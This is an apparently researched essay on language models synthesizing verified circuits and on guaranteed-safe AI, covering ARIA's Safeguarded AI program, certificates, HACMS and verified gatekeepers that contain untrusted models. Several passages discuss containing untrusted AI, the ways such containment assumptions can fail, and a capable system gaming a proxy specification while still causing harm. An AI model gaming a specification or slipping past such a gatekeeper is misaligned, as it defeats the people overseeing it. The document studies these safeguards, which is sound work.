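Schmitt and colleagues explain the difference by four changes: they included unrealizable specifications, asked for Verilog, returned counterexamples and allowed more reasoning. (Their comparison lists GPT-5 with 229 of 1,586, which makes the difference look larger than it is, because Egolf and colleagues tried only 433.)

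Neither counterexamples nor unrealizable specifications can explain much of the improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications before it received any counterexamples. Of these, 752 were unrealizable, but the other 640 were realizable, which is more than Egolf and colleagues tried in total.

The amount of reasoning makes a large difference for GPT-5.5. It solved 123 specifications with reasoning switched off, 911 at the low setting, 1,287 at medium, 1,378 at high and 1,392 at the highest. But GPT-5 produced about 8,900 tokens per answer in SMV, while GPT-5.5 at the medium setting used about 3,450 reasoning tokens and still solved 81% of the library. A higher token limit would probably have helped GPT-5 in the 72 cases where it reached the limit, but most of the difference between the two models' results seems to come from the newer model, from Verilog, or from both. Nobody has run GPT-5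 with the Verilog prompt, so we can't separate the two effects.

GPT-5's results in SMV and AIGER show that the choice of language matters. In Verilog, the code for a circuit also need not get longer as the number of clients grows. One specification in the library describes a detector that signals when all of 27 clients have finished. Any correct controller has to remember which clients have finished so far, so it needs about 134 million states. An algorithm that lists the states one by one has to go through all of them, but GPT-5.5 or Gemini can write the controller in under twenty lines, with one 27-bit register that collects the signals and resets once all of them have arrived.

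The SYNTCOMP library is public, so the models may have seen specifications and even solutions during training. The result without reasoning suggests that they did not simply recall the answers, because recall should need little reasoning. This evidence is indirect, though, and testing the models on new, unpublished specifications would settle the matter better.

Counterexamples led to 162 additional solutions from Gemini and 75 from GPT-5.5. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports that counterexamples from a verifier also substantially improved language models' results on another task, inferring a text pattern from examples. The improvement was greater when the verifier clustered the counterexamples.

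A counterexample shows a failing run but not the cause, which the model has to find, and models may be weak at this. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tested models on finite-state controllers synthesized from SYNTCOMP specifications. DeepSeek R1 simulated 96% of steps correctly, but when asked which inputs had been necessary for an output, it was right only 32% of the time. The typical mistake was to list inputs that made no difference. R1 is now an old model, so the weakness may have shrunk.

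### How large is the lead?

Conventional tools can now do better than their 2025 competition results. In April 2026 Křetínský and colleagues ran SemML 2.0 on 1,585 specifications from the same library, with 30 minutes for each. It produced state machines for 1,391 and circuits for 1,375. In a faster mode that makes larger circuits, it reached 1,392, the same number GPT-5.5 solved at its first attempt. The model's lead over the best conventional tool is therefore 75 specifications rather than 170, and it comes from the two repairs. The comparison is rough because the hardware and time limits differ, and Schmitt and colleagues did not include SemML 2.0.

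Most specifications in the library don't distinguish good tools from each other. All four tools that Křetínský and colleagues tested solved 924 of the specifications in under ten seconds each, and none of the four solved any of another 128.

The models' advantage is clearer on large instances. Schmitt and colleagues took the largest version of each of their 57 families of parameterized specifications. GPT-5.5 solved an average of 41 of the 57 over three runs, without any repairs, while ltlsynt and the first SemML solved 19.

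These results are consistent with the doubly exponential bound, which concerns the worst case, but they are evidence about how often people write formulas that need enormous circuits. In 2012, Fearnley and colleagues could only suggest that practical specifications may well have small controllers. GPT-5.5 has now written a small controller, or an equally compact counter-strategy, for 92% of this library.

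SYNT (2026), the field's annual workshop, scheduled the SYNTCOMP 2026 results for 25 July, followed by a talk on *Natural Synthesis*. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these experiments with newer models since. Models have improved a good deal since GPT-5.5, so its score probably understates what they can do today.

### An untrusted model and a trusted checker

Nobody has to trust the language model in this loop, because the checker will reject any circuit that violates the formulas. The model may guess, misread the specification or give a wrong argument for its circuit, but an incorrect circuit only wastes time.

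The user does have to trust the model checker, the programs that translate the Verilog and the specification for it, and the setup of the check. Egolf and colleagues, for example, had to turn on an option in the checker that rules out machines that get stuck after a few steps. LTL formulas describe infinite runs, so such a machine has no runs that could violate them and would otherwise pass trivially. These risks are limited and familiar, and they stay the same when a stronger reasoning model replaces the old one.

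The loop can deliver only circuits that the checker can verify. Model checking is much easier than synthesis in the worst case, but the checker now receives circuits for specifications that were previously too hard to synthesize from. Schmitt and colleagues report that a significant fraction of their unsolved cases are circuits on which the checker ran out of time, so the models may have solved more than the 1,467. In the earlier study, the checker timed out on 41 of GPT-5's answers in SMV, about as many as it showed to be wrong.

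The checker also timed out on 42 of ltlsynt's controllers, but those are still covered by the correctness proof of ltlsynt's algorithm, whereas nothing guarantees that an unchecked circuit from a language model is correct. When the loop fails, the engineer also doesn't learn whether the specification is realizable, which a conventional algorithm would determine given enough time and memory.

Schmitt and colleagues reduce the work by splitting the check. If a specification has the form "assumptions imply guarantees" with ten guarantees, the checker examines each guarantee separately under all the assumptions. This gives ten smaller problems, and the feedback to the model identifies which guarantee its circuit violates. Splitting the check doesn't remove the bottleneck, and the researchers list better methods for verifying hardware as a next step.

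### One circuit for any number of clients

A Verilog module can have a parameter n for the number of clients, which the engineer sets later. Schmitt and colleagues therefore asked the models for a single module per family that works for every n. Gemini solved 35 of the 57 families on average, and 38 with counterexamples. GPT-5.5 solved about 36 with or without them. These results are only slightly below what the models achieved for the largest single instance of each family, so the general task seems only a little harder for them.

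Here "solved" means something weaker than before. No algorithm can decide for every parameterized module whether it is correct for all n, so the researchers checked the circuits for particular values of n, up to the largest in the SYNTCOMP library. A failed check still gives a real counterexample, but passing every check shows only that the module is correct for the values tested.

An arbiter that serves its clients in turn might track whose turn it is with a five-bit counter. Five bits can distinguish only 32 clients, so the arbiter would pass every check up to n = 32 but never serve client 33. In special cases, a theorem shows that a design that passes the checks up to a certain size is correct at every size. That size is four for the rings of identical controllers that Jacobs and Bloem studied. Schmitt and colleagues had no such theorem for their 57 families, so a proof for all n would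 need a separate argument for each module.

The experiment also provides little evidence about controllers that can't see each other's inputs. Jacobs and Bloem wanted a separate controller for each client, but the Verilog module is a single controller that sees every client's signals.

### Starting from English

All the experiments so far start from a finished specification. To test whether the models can help write one, Schmitt and colleagues described each of the 57 families in English, with the parameter at its largest value. Gemini had to translate each description into SYNTCOMP's format, a task called autoformalization. If the translation contained a syntax error, Gemini could correct it, with three attempts in total.

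For each description the researchers already had the original specification from the library, which served as a reference. A program tried for up to 30 minutes to determine whether the two were logically equivalent. The averages over three runs were:

| Translation | Number out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 9.3 |
| Proved different from the reference | 8.7 |
| Not decided in time | 26.3 |
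| Still malformed after three attempts | 12.7 |

In cases where the comparison finished, the translation differed from the reference about as often as it matched. Not every difference is a mistake, because an English sentence can have several reasonable readings, and a translation may be slightly stricter than the reference. Some of the malformed translations were close to correct.

Gemini next wrote circuits from its translations. About 34 of the 57 circuits provably satisfied the translated specification, but the checker could prove only about 26 of these correct against the reference. The other eight, almost a quarter, are proven correct against a formula that may not match the description. Some of them may be correct, since the checker can run out of time on the reference as well. A real project has no reference, so the engineer would see 34 verified circuits and be unable to tell which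 eight are doubtful.

Gemini did slightly better when it wrote the circuit directly from the English text instead of translating the text into a formula first. About 32 of the circuits written directly satisfied the reference, compared with 30 of those written from a formula. Outside the experiment, a formula is still necessary because the model checker needs one to check the circuit against.

The descriptions were also unusually good, because the people who wrote them know temporal logic and had the formulas in front of them. In the description of the 27-client detector, the output must come "in the current or a future cycle" if every client's signal does, which restates the formula in words. The students in Tel Aviv had no finished formulas to describe. Even an accurate translation will lack any requirement that is missing from the text.

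### Asking the user what they meant

Software engineers have the same problem with code that language models write from a short request. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user may want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or remove every number that repeats (1, 3, 4). A model will pick one reading without mentioning the other. Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning such requests into specifications that a computer can check, which can range from a few test cases to a complete formal description. He sees validating the specification as the main difficulty, because only the user knows whether it is right.

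One way to validate a specification is to test whether it accepts the correct output for each test input and rejects altered versions of that output. Such testing exposed a mistake in a specification GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and no element to occur twice in the result. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. It should also have required every common element to appear in the result. The same kind of omission allows an arbiter to satisfy its specification by never granting the bus.

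The test needs correct outputs to start from, and these again come from the user. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, tries to ask for as few as possible. It has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether one of those outputs is right. For the common elements of the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, it might propose 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

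TiCoder finds the revealing example itself, whereas GR1MINE depends on the engineer to supply it. For the two-client arbiter, TiCoder could compare a controller that alternates its grants with one that grants the bus only on request. The two behave differently when neither client makes a request, so the engineer would have to say whether unrequested grants are acceptable. But this question comes up only if the candidates differ on that point. If the model misreads the engineer's instructions the same way every time, all the candidates behave alike and the method does not reveal the mistake.

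Nobody has yet shown that this works for reactive systems. Most of the evidence Lahiri cites comes from small, self-contained functions, and he lists concurrency and changing internal state among the open problems. Liveness properties add another difficulty, because no finite test can show a client waiting forever. A tool would have to present runs that end in a repeating loop, as model checkers do, and the user would have to recognize from the loop that something is wrong.

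## What do guaranteed-safe AI programs now propose to build?

The framework for guaranteed-safe AI leaves many design choices open. Dalrymple and colleagues describe many versions of the world model, the safety specification and the verifier, and rank them by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has been trying to turn these ideas into working tools since 2024. Its program was first aimed at power grids and clinical trials and now concentrates on security software.

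### World models

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
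| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Level 5 is attainable for some specifications because they need no world model. The arbiter that alternates its grants, for example, never issues two at once, whatever the clients do. Guaranteeing that a robot will reach its destination, however, requires assumptions about obstacles.

At level 4, the model is a sound abstraction, which leaves out detail but allows everything the real system might do. The grids of cells used in continuous control are an example. Dalrymple and colleagues expect producing and verifying such models to take an immense amount of computation. They suggest building the models in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and a molecule as atoms.

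For a system that deals with people or the economy, engineers may not be able to write an accurate enough model by hand. A language model could write it as a probabilistic program, which experts can read and correct, or a learning algorithm could infer it from data. Learned models tend to be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. Bayesian inference avoids this in principle by weighting every hypothesis by how well it fits the data, but the exact calculation is usually infeasible. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

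The definition of GS AI requires the model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. Leaving something out is worse than estimating it imprecisely, because the verifier can't check what the model doesn't contain. If a household robot's world model has no stove, a proof that the robot never harms anyone doesn't cover stove fires, and nothing in the proof shows the omission.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the system takes one step per second and ε is one in a million, the guarantee is 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day, and practically zero for a year. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is hard for effects nobody has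 thought of.

They therefore recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup controller ready to take over, since one can't simply switch off the controller of a moving car. Developers could also approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before extending its use, but this helps only if they re-examine the model as well as the proof.

### Specifications

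The scale for specifications runs from none at level 0 to a complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts, at level 7. At level 1 a pool of human judges evaluates the system, and at level 2 a black-box AI system interprets a specification in ordinary language. Hand-written formulas for limited properties begin at level 3, which includes the arbiter's formulas and the requirements for the Dutch bridges. A level 4 specification is also a logical formula, but a neural network determines whether a term such as "pedestrian" applies to the sensor data. At level 5 AI systems write the parts of the specification and people audit all of them. At level 6 people write comprehensive specifications by hand.

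Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

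An engineer can replace harm with something easier to measure, but a capable system that optimizes for the substitute may find ways to do well on it while still causing harm. The specification could instead be learned from human choices, but many sets of preferences can explain the same choices, and often even unlimited data doesn't determine which set is right. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that better AI will help by finding flaws in proposed specifications and cases where two candidates differ.

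Some useful specifications are much easier to write. One can define safe driving for a whole car even if nobody can define correct behaviour for its object-recognition neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues also list computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area.

### Verifiers

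The lower half of the scale for verifiers consists of testing. Level 1 is improvised testing, and later levels in this half include automated searches for inputs that make the system fail. At level 5, these searches also examine the system's internal states. Searches at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. A level 8 verifier can also determine how much it has left uncovered when it stops. Level 9 provides a sound upper bound, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

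Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher, although their definition of GS AI also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs. People don't have to understand the proof if they understand the program that checks it, which may be only a few hundred lines long.

Proofs about software have required a lot of specialized labour, so the proposal is to automate that labour. One AI model would translate mathematics and computer science from prose into formal statements, another would try to prove them, and both would learn from the successes. These models would interact only with a theorem prover and have little information about the outside world, which limits the harm they could do.

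The framework doesn't require anyone to understand the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model may be simpler than a policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well, but they call this an empirical question that depends on the domain. The device drivers that Ryzhyk and Walker synthesized are a counterexample, since their specifications, including models of the devices, were much longer than the code.

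### Related proposals

Dalrymple and colleagues include several earlier agendas in the same family. One, proposed by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in 2023, starts with hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the chips. Sensors, memory and processors would come with proofs based on physics and would reveal any tampering. Engineers would combine them into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Where possible, AI tools would extract the algorithm a neural network has learned, and ordinary verified code would replace the network.

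Sanjit Seshia and colleagues set out 15 principles for verified AI in 2022. They recommend replacing neural networks in the proof with simpler abstractions and splitting the proof into parts, as in the two-drone example. Since many AI components have no specification of their own, an algorithm has to infer what each component must guarantee to the others.

The 2024 version of Yoshua Bengio's proposal concentrates on the world model. A neural network learns to estimate the probability of each theory about the world given the data, and its estimates should approach the correct probabilities as training continues. The proposal corresponds to level 2 on the scale of world models, or level 4 if the resulting model passes additional checks.

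### What a certificate proves

ARIA's current plans rely heavily on certificates. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's May 2026 thesis, program director Nora Ammann describes a certificate as a compact mathematical object that is far easier to check than to find, and whose existence implies the desired property.

Suppose a heating system halves the difference x between a room's temperature and its target at every step. Draughts and sunshine add a disturbance d of at most 1 degree in either direction:

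x_next = x/2 + d, where −1 ≤ d ≤ 1

The specification requires the temperature to stay within 3 degrees of the target. Nobody can test every infinite sequence of disturbances, but the set of values from −2 to 2 can serve as a certificate. A checker has to confirm three facts:

- The room starts inside the set.
- Every value in the set is within the limit of 3.
- No step leads out of the set. Half of a difference of at most 2 is at most 1, and the disturbance adds at most 1, so the next difference is again at most 2.

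By induction, the temperature never leaves the set and never breaks the limit.

Now suppose somebody leaves a window open and the disturbance can reach 1.6 degrees. If it raises the temperature by that amount at every step, a room that starts at its target will be 1.6, 2.4, 2.8, 3.0 and then 3.1 degrees too warm. The old certificate still passes all three checks, because the checks use a model in which the disturbance is at most 1 degree.

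If an engineer corrects the model, the third check fails, since a difference of 2 can now lead to 2.6. But a failed certificate doesn't prove that the system is unsafe. With disturbances of up to 1.4 degrees, for example, the set from −2 to 2 also fails, but the set from −2.8 to 2.8 passes. A disturbance of up to D requires a set from −2D to 2D, so the limit of 3 holds as long as D is at most 1.5.

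A run-time monitor can detect the open window at the first step if it calculates x_next − x/2. The result is 1.6, which shows that the model is wrong. If the monitor only checks whether the temperature is in the certified set, it detects nothing until the second step, because after the first step the room is 1.6 degrees too warm, which is still inside the set.

Control engineers have long used a related certificate, the Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that falls as the system settles. In the original example, the size of x can serve as that number. Its excess over 2 at least halves at every step, so a room that is 10 degrees off target will be at most 6 degrees off after one step, 4 after two and 3 after three.

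For a power grid with a neural controller, writing such a function by hand may be hopeless. Ammann therefore wants AI systems to train neural networks to serve as certificates, and a small trusted program to check them. When a check fails, the AI system uses the counterexample in its next attempt, as a language model does when it is paired with a model checker for reactive synthesis.

### ARIA changes its plans

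ARIA launched its £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, in 2024. The central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid (ARIA, 2024). Some teams would develop languages and software for models, specifications and certificates. Others would adapt AI to use these tools or try out the gatekeeper in practice.

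ARIA planned to award a single £18 million grant for the machine-learning part and invited applications until 1 October 2025, but then cancelled the whole track. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities ARIA wanted to pay for would probably arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would have been successful.

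ARIA later also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems. It had hoped to show that deploying AI through a gatekeeper is much less risky than offering access to a general-purpose chat model. According to the program's overview page, *Safeguarded AI*, this plan assumed that the riskiest AI might not become openly available, and rapid progress proved this false.

Existing projects could continue. In one, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

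Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. In her thesis, Ammann moves the £18 million to the tools and gives another reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient instead. These reasons concern politics and the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that gatekeepers cannot work. But it postpones the experiment that would have tested one in a physical system.

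ARIA wants a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, continuous motion, chance and neural networks. The language should also represent uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. Ammann compares the goal to the relational model of 1970, the basis of SQL databases. Many AI agents would work in parallel on a shared store of models and proofs, which would accept a theorem only with a valid proof. The program runs until the end of 2027.

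### Writing and auditing specifications

Ammann writes that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to understand and audit carefully. A separate part of the program is supposed to build tools for this.

For authoring, people and AI systems would develop models and specifications together, moving between informal descriptions, formulas and diagrams. The tools should also help people state requirements that they know only tacitly or that are spread across several organizations. For auditing, the tools should show edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and record who or what made each choice. Once a system is running, they should compare observations with the world model, as the monitor for the open window does.

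Ammann also treats specifications as political choices, because they determine which risks are acceptable and to whom. One of her examples is a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The program funds research on how the people affected could deliberate over such limits and how to combine their preferences. It also covers how a regulator can know that a proof applies to the system a company has deployed, especially if the company wants to keep the details private.

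So far these are aims. The thesis describes what auditing tools should do but gives no method for finding a requirement that nobody has thought of. The student teams in Tel Aviv found most of their omissions by watching controllers run. ARIA's plans for cybersecurity include a comparable test, in which independent experts attack the finished software.

### The precedent: HACMS

The program's main evidence that formal methods can protect real systems comes from HACMS, a research program of the US defence agency DARPA. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, is now ARIA's chief executive. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how security experts first spent six weeks attacking several vehicles, with full access to the source code and documentation, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator,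 and crash the operator's computer.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, partly in a new programming language that rules out common memory errors. The result had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and almost all the original functions. The researchers proved three properties:

- The software never accesses memory in an unsafe way.
- It ignores every message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authenticated sender.
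- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually has its effect on the motor controller.

The attackers had another six weeks with full access to the code and failed to break in. The program also applied its methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

The third property is a liveness guarantee with an explicit limit, because an attacker who jams the radio can keep messages from arriving. HACMS also assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers couldn't physically access it. Within these limits, the test is good evidence that proofs can remove whole classes of weaknesses. But none of the three properties concerns where the quadcopter flies. An authorized operator could still steer it into a crowd, so we can't learn much from the result about how to specify harm in the physical world.

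### Starting with cybersecurity

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for verified security software. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that attacks through a network are unusually well suited to formal methods. An attacker can only send bits, so in principle engineers can describe everything the attacker might do and prove that the software never misbehaves. This excludes attacks that trick employees, tamper with suppliers or exploit physical side effects of a chip.

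One suggested target is a server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log into remote machines. An attacker may send it any sequence of bytes, so the engineer needs no assumptions about this input. That comes close to level 5 on the scale of world models.

Another example is the software that decides which devices in a private network may connect to each other. The proof would have to show that only authorized devices can find and reach the others, even as administrators add devices, replace keys and withdraw permissions. It would assume that the encryption works and that whoever issues the devices' identities is trustworthy. If an attacker obtains a valid identity from that issuer, the proof remains correct, but the attacker gets whatever access the policy grants that identity.

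The main obstacle has been labour. ARIA cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, and expects AI to reduce it. In a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, language models had to write programs with proofs for 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Like SYNTCOMP, this benchmark starts from finished specifications.

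ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may omit real attacks and that assumptions may fail in use. Its teams therefore work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for one, and in the last week they study the results and choose the next target. They must also publish all specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them. A successful attack could reveal a missing requirement or false assumption that a proof checker would never detect, although one week of attacks is a much shorter test than the six weeks in HACMS.

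ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In its call, ARIA scheduled the first cycle to start on 1 September 2026, so the earliest attacks on verified components were due in October. Other teams can still apply, and ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page that it will review proposals quarterly.

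## Do the difficulties of synthesis carry over to guaranteed-safe AI?

The difficulty of computing a controller carries over only in part, because developers of GS AI can train a policy first and check it afterwards. The difficulties of writing a complete specification and finding true assumptions do carry over, and critics of GS AI have concentrated on them. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. He objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because a proof connects the specification to the implementation, but somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world.

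Moving a problem can still be worthwhile. The Dutch engineers moved the question of a bridge's safety from the control code to a list of written requirements, which bridge experts could read and correct. So for each difficulty of synthesis, we need to know whether it becomes easier where GS AI moves it.

### Checking a policy instead of constructing one

Checking a circuit against a specification takes much less computation in the worst case than synthesizing one. A 2026 approach relied on this difference, with language models generating candidate circuits and a model checker rejecting the wrong ones.

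But a verifier has to be able to check the policy. Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the GS AI position paper, helped plan the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities. Its contributors agreed that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems.

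Most defenders of GS AI accept this and don't try to prove anything about the neural network itself. They would put the network behind a gatekeeper that lets an action or a program through to the world only if it comes with a valid proof.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved that no set of rules with checkable evidence lets such a gatekeeper accept every safe program without also accepting an unsafe one. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform a forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it means proving the conjecture. A time limit on the programs makes their safety decidable, but a checker that is always right must then run some programs for almost the whole limit.

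The theorem poses little problem for GS AI, because a gatekeeper may reject safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows that the gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The obstruction was rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, and only a program built for the purpose produces it reliably. Proponents of GS AI have long answered objections based on the halting problem in the same way, saying that they design systems to be verified and don't need to verify arbitrary ones. The synthesis record supports this answer, since the doubly exponential worst case was a poor predictor of difficulty for most of the SYNTCOMP library.

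Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, built a gatekeeper for actions by verifying PocketFlow, a small framework that turns a language model's outputs into actions such as writing a file. Their proof allows the model to return any action of the permitted types at any step, so the AI has the role of the environment in a synthesis game. The framework must enforce its rules for every sequence of these actions, so the proof does not depend on the model's size or training.

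The proof covers only rules about actions, such as a ban on sending data to an unknown address, and cannot guarantee that the model is truthful. It also assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the interface that Moon and Varshney modelled. A bug in the operating system could make that assumption false.

Verifying only a few steps at a time also makes checking easier. The verifier confirms that after each action, a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety. This works if somebody has already found the states from which the backup controller can succeed. Finding them is itself a synthesis problem, like computing the shield for the water tank, but a much smaller one than constructing the whole policy.

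### Probabilities instead of an adversary

Classical synthesis demands a controller that wins against every environment, and this excludes many useful systems. Suppose a car drives past a pedestrian who could step into its lane within half a second. The car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the pedestrian steps out, the car must either get past within that half second or stop in time. At a speed of v metres per second, it covers v/2 metres in half a second and needs v²/16 metres to stop. One of the two is always possible only if

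v²/16 ≤ v/2

which means that v is at most 8 metres per second, or about 29 km/h. (The real limit is lower, because cars have a length and brakes take time to act.) A policy that passes pedestrians at 50 km/h fails this test however rarely people step out.

A common defence of GS AI is that a world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound abstraction. A sound model protects against surprises, but the more behaviours it allows, the fewer policies pass verification, as with the coarse grids in continuous control. In the example, if the engineer can put a probability on a pedestrian stepping out, a policy that drives faster may pass with a small, stated risk.

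However, probabilities do not reduce the computation that synthesis needs in the worst case. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) and *Two Variable vs. Linear Temporal Logic in Model Checking and Games* (Benedikt, Lenhardt and Worrell, 2013) cover the probabilistic cases. A Markov chain is a system in which what happens next depends only on chance, while a Markov decision process also contains choices.

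| Task for an LTL formula | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| Check a finished controller | PSPACE-complete |
| Find the probability of success in a Markov chain | PSPACE-complete |
| Find the best probability in a Markov decision process | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Find a strategy that wins against every environment | 2EXPTIME-complete |

A random environment can create much of the difficulty that an adversarial one does. In the proof that synthesis takes doubly exponential time, the controller has to write every cell of a tape correctly because the environment might mark any of them. If the environment marks a cell at random instead, every cell has a nonzero probability of being marked, so a policy that must succeed with probability 1 still has to write them all correctly.

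Even checking a finished policy may fall in the third row, because the world models that Dalrymple and colleagues want return sets of probability distributions. Fixing the policy determines what the AI system does, but the environment can still choose a distribution from each set. The verifier has to bound the probability of failure for every possible choice, which means analysing a Markov decision process in which the environment makes the decisions. In this setting, checking complicated formulas is no easier than synthesis. For a simple rule such as "never enter these states", the formula adds almost no computation, and most requirements in the successful applications of synthesis were this simple.

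The probabilities themselves must be obtained somehow, and testing may not be enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a finite amount of testing in an unknown environment cannot guarantee a near-optimal policy for a specification about infinite runs. In their example, an agent has two actions. At each attempt, one leads to a good state with probability p, the other leads to a bad state with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. If p is one in ten million, a million attempts have less than a 10% chance of revealing which action is which, and for any longer test there is a smaller p that causes the same problem. An agent that settles on the wrong action and runs forever is certain to end up in the bad state.

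Extra information can restore the guarantee. According to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), earlier methods required the engineer to know, for instance, which transitions are possible or how small a nonzero transition probability can be. These are again assumptions about the environment.

Testing is enough in principle for limited periods of operation. If a system runs for three million steps without a failure, the probability of failure per step is at most about one in a million, with 95% confidence. At one step per second, this test takes five weeks and bounds the risk of a failure during an hour of operation at about 0.4%. It provides almost no information about the risk over a year. This supports Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestion of approving systems for a limited time.

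The calculation also requires conditions to stay the same, but a new policy changes them by visiting states the old one avoided. Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe. A model can predict almost every recorded step correctly and still be wrong about a rare state that a new policy steers toward.

Probabilities do help with monitoring. No monitor can refute the assumption that a client will eventually release the bus. Suppose the model instead gives the client at least a 1% chance of releasing the bus at each step, whatever has happened before. Somebody still has to justify the 1%, but a monitor can now provide strong evidence against it, because under the model a wait of 1,000 steps has a probability of at most about one in 23,000.

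### Which obstacles were a matter of labour?

Defenders of GS AI expect AI systems to take over most of the work of modelling and proving. This would remove some of the old obstacles more completely than others.

| Obstacle in synthesis | What overcoming it requires | What AI can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a correct controller | Search | Most of the work, for specifications like those in SYNTCOMP |
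| Proving that a system meets its specification | Search and skilled labour | A growing share of the work |
| Translating a requirement into a formula | Labour, and somebody to confirm the meaning | Drafts and test cases |
| Noticing a missing requirement | Knowing what people want | Suggestions |
| Justifying an assumption | Evidence about the environment | Analysis of the evidence, and help in collecting it |

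Moon and Varshney's project shows how far automated proof has come. Language models wrote the specification, the formal model of the framework and the proof, and the verification tool Dafny checked the result. To keep the models from writing trivially true specifications, the researchers limited the information the models had when deriving the safety properties. Further checks rejected vacuous specifications. But a specification can pass these checks and still lack a rule that nobody thought of, as with the vacuity checks for synthesis.

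Translation is less reliable. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a planning language had the right meaning. Newer models probably do better. The more serious problem is that wrong translations are usually well-formed, so a verifier accepts them and proves the wrong property.

A dispute over DNA synthesis machines shows that some difficulties would remain even if proofs became easy to produce. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring such machines to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't even know what much of human RNA does.

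Defenders answer that the machine needs only a list of approved sequences, which a biosafety board would maintain, and a proof that it cannot make anything else. A more ambitious version would reject every sequence that encodes a protein that can carry a virus into human cells, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

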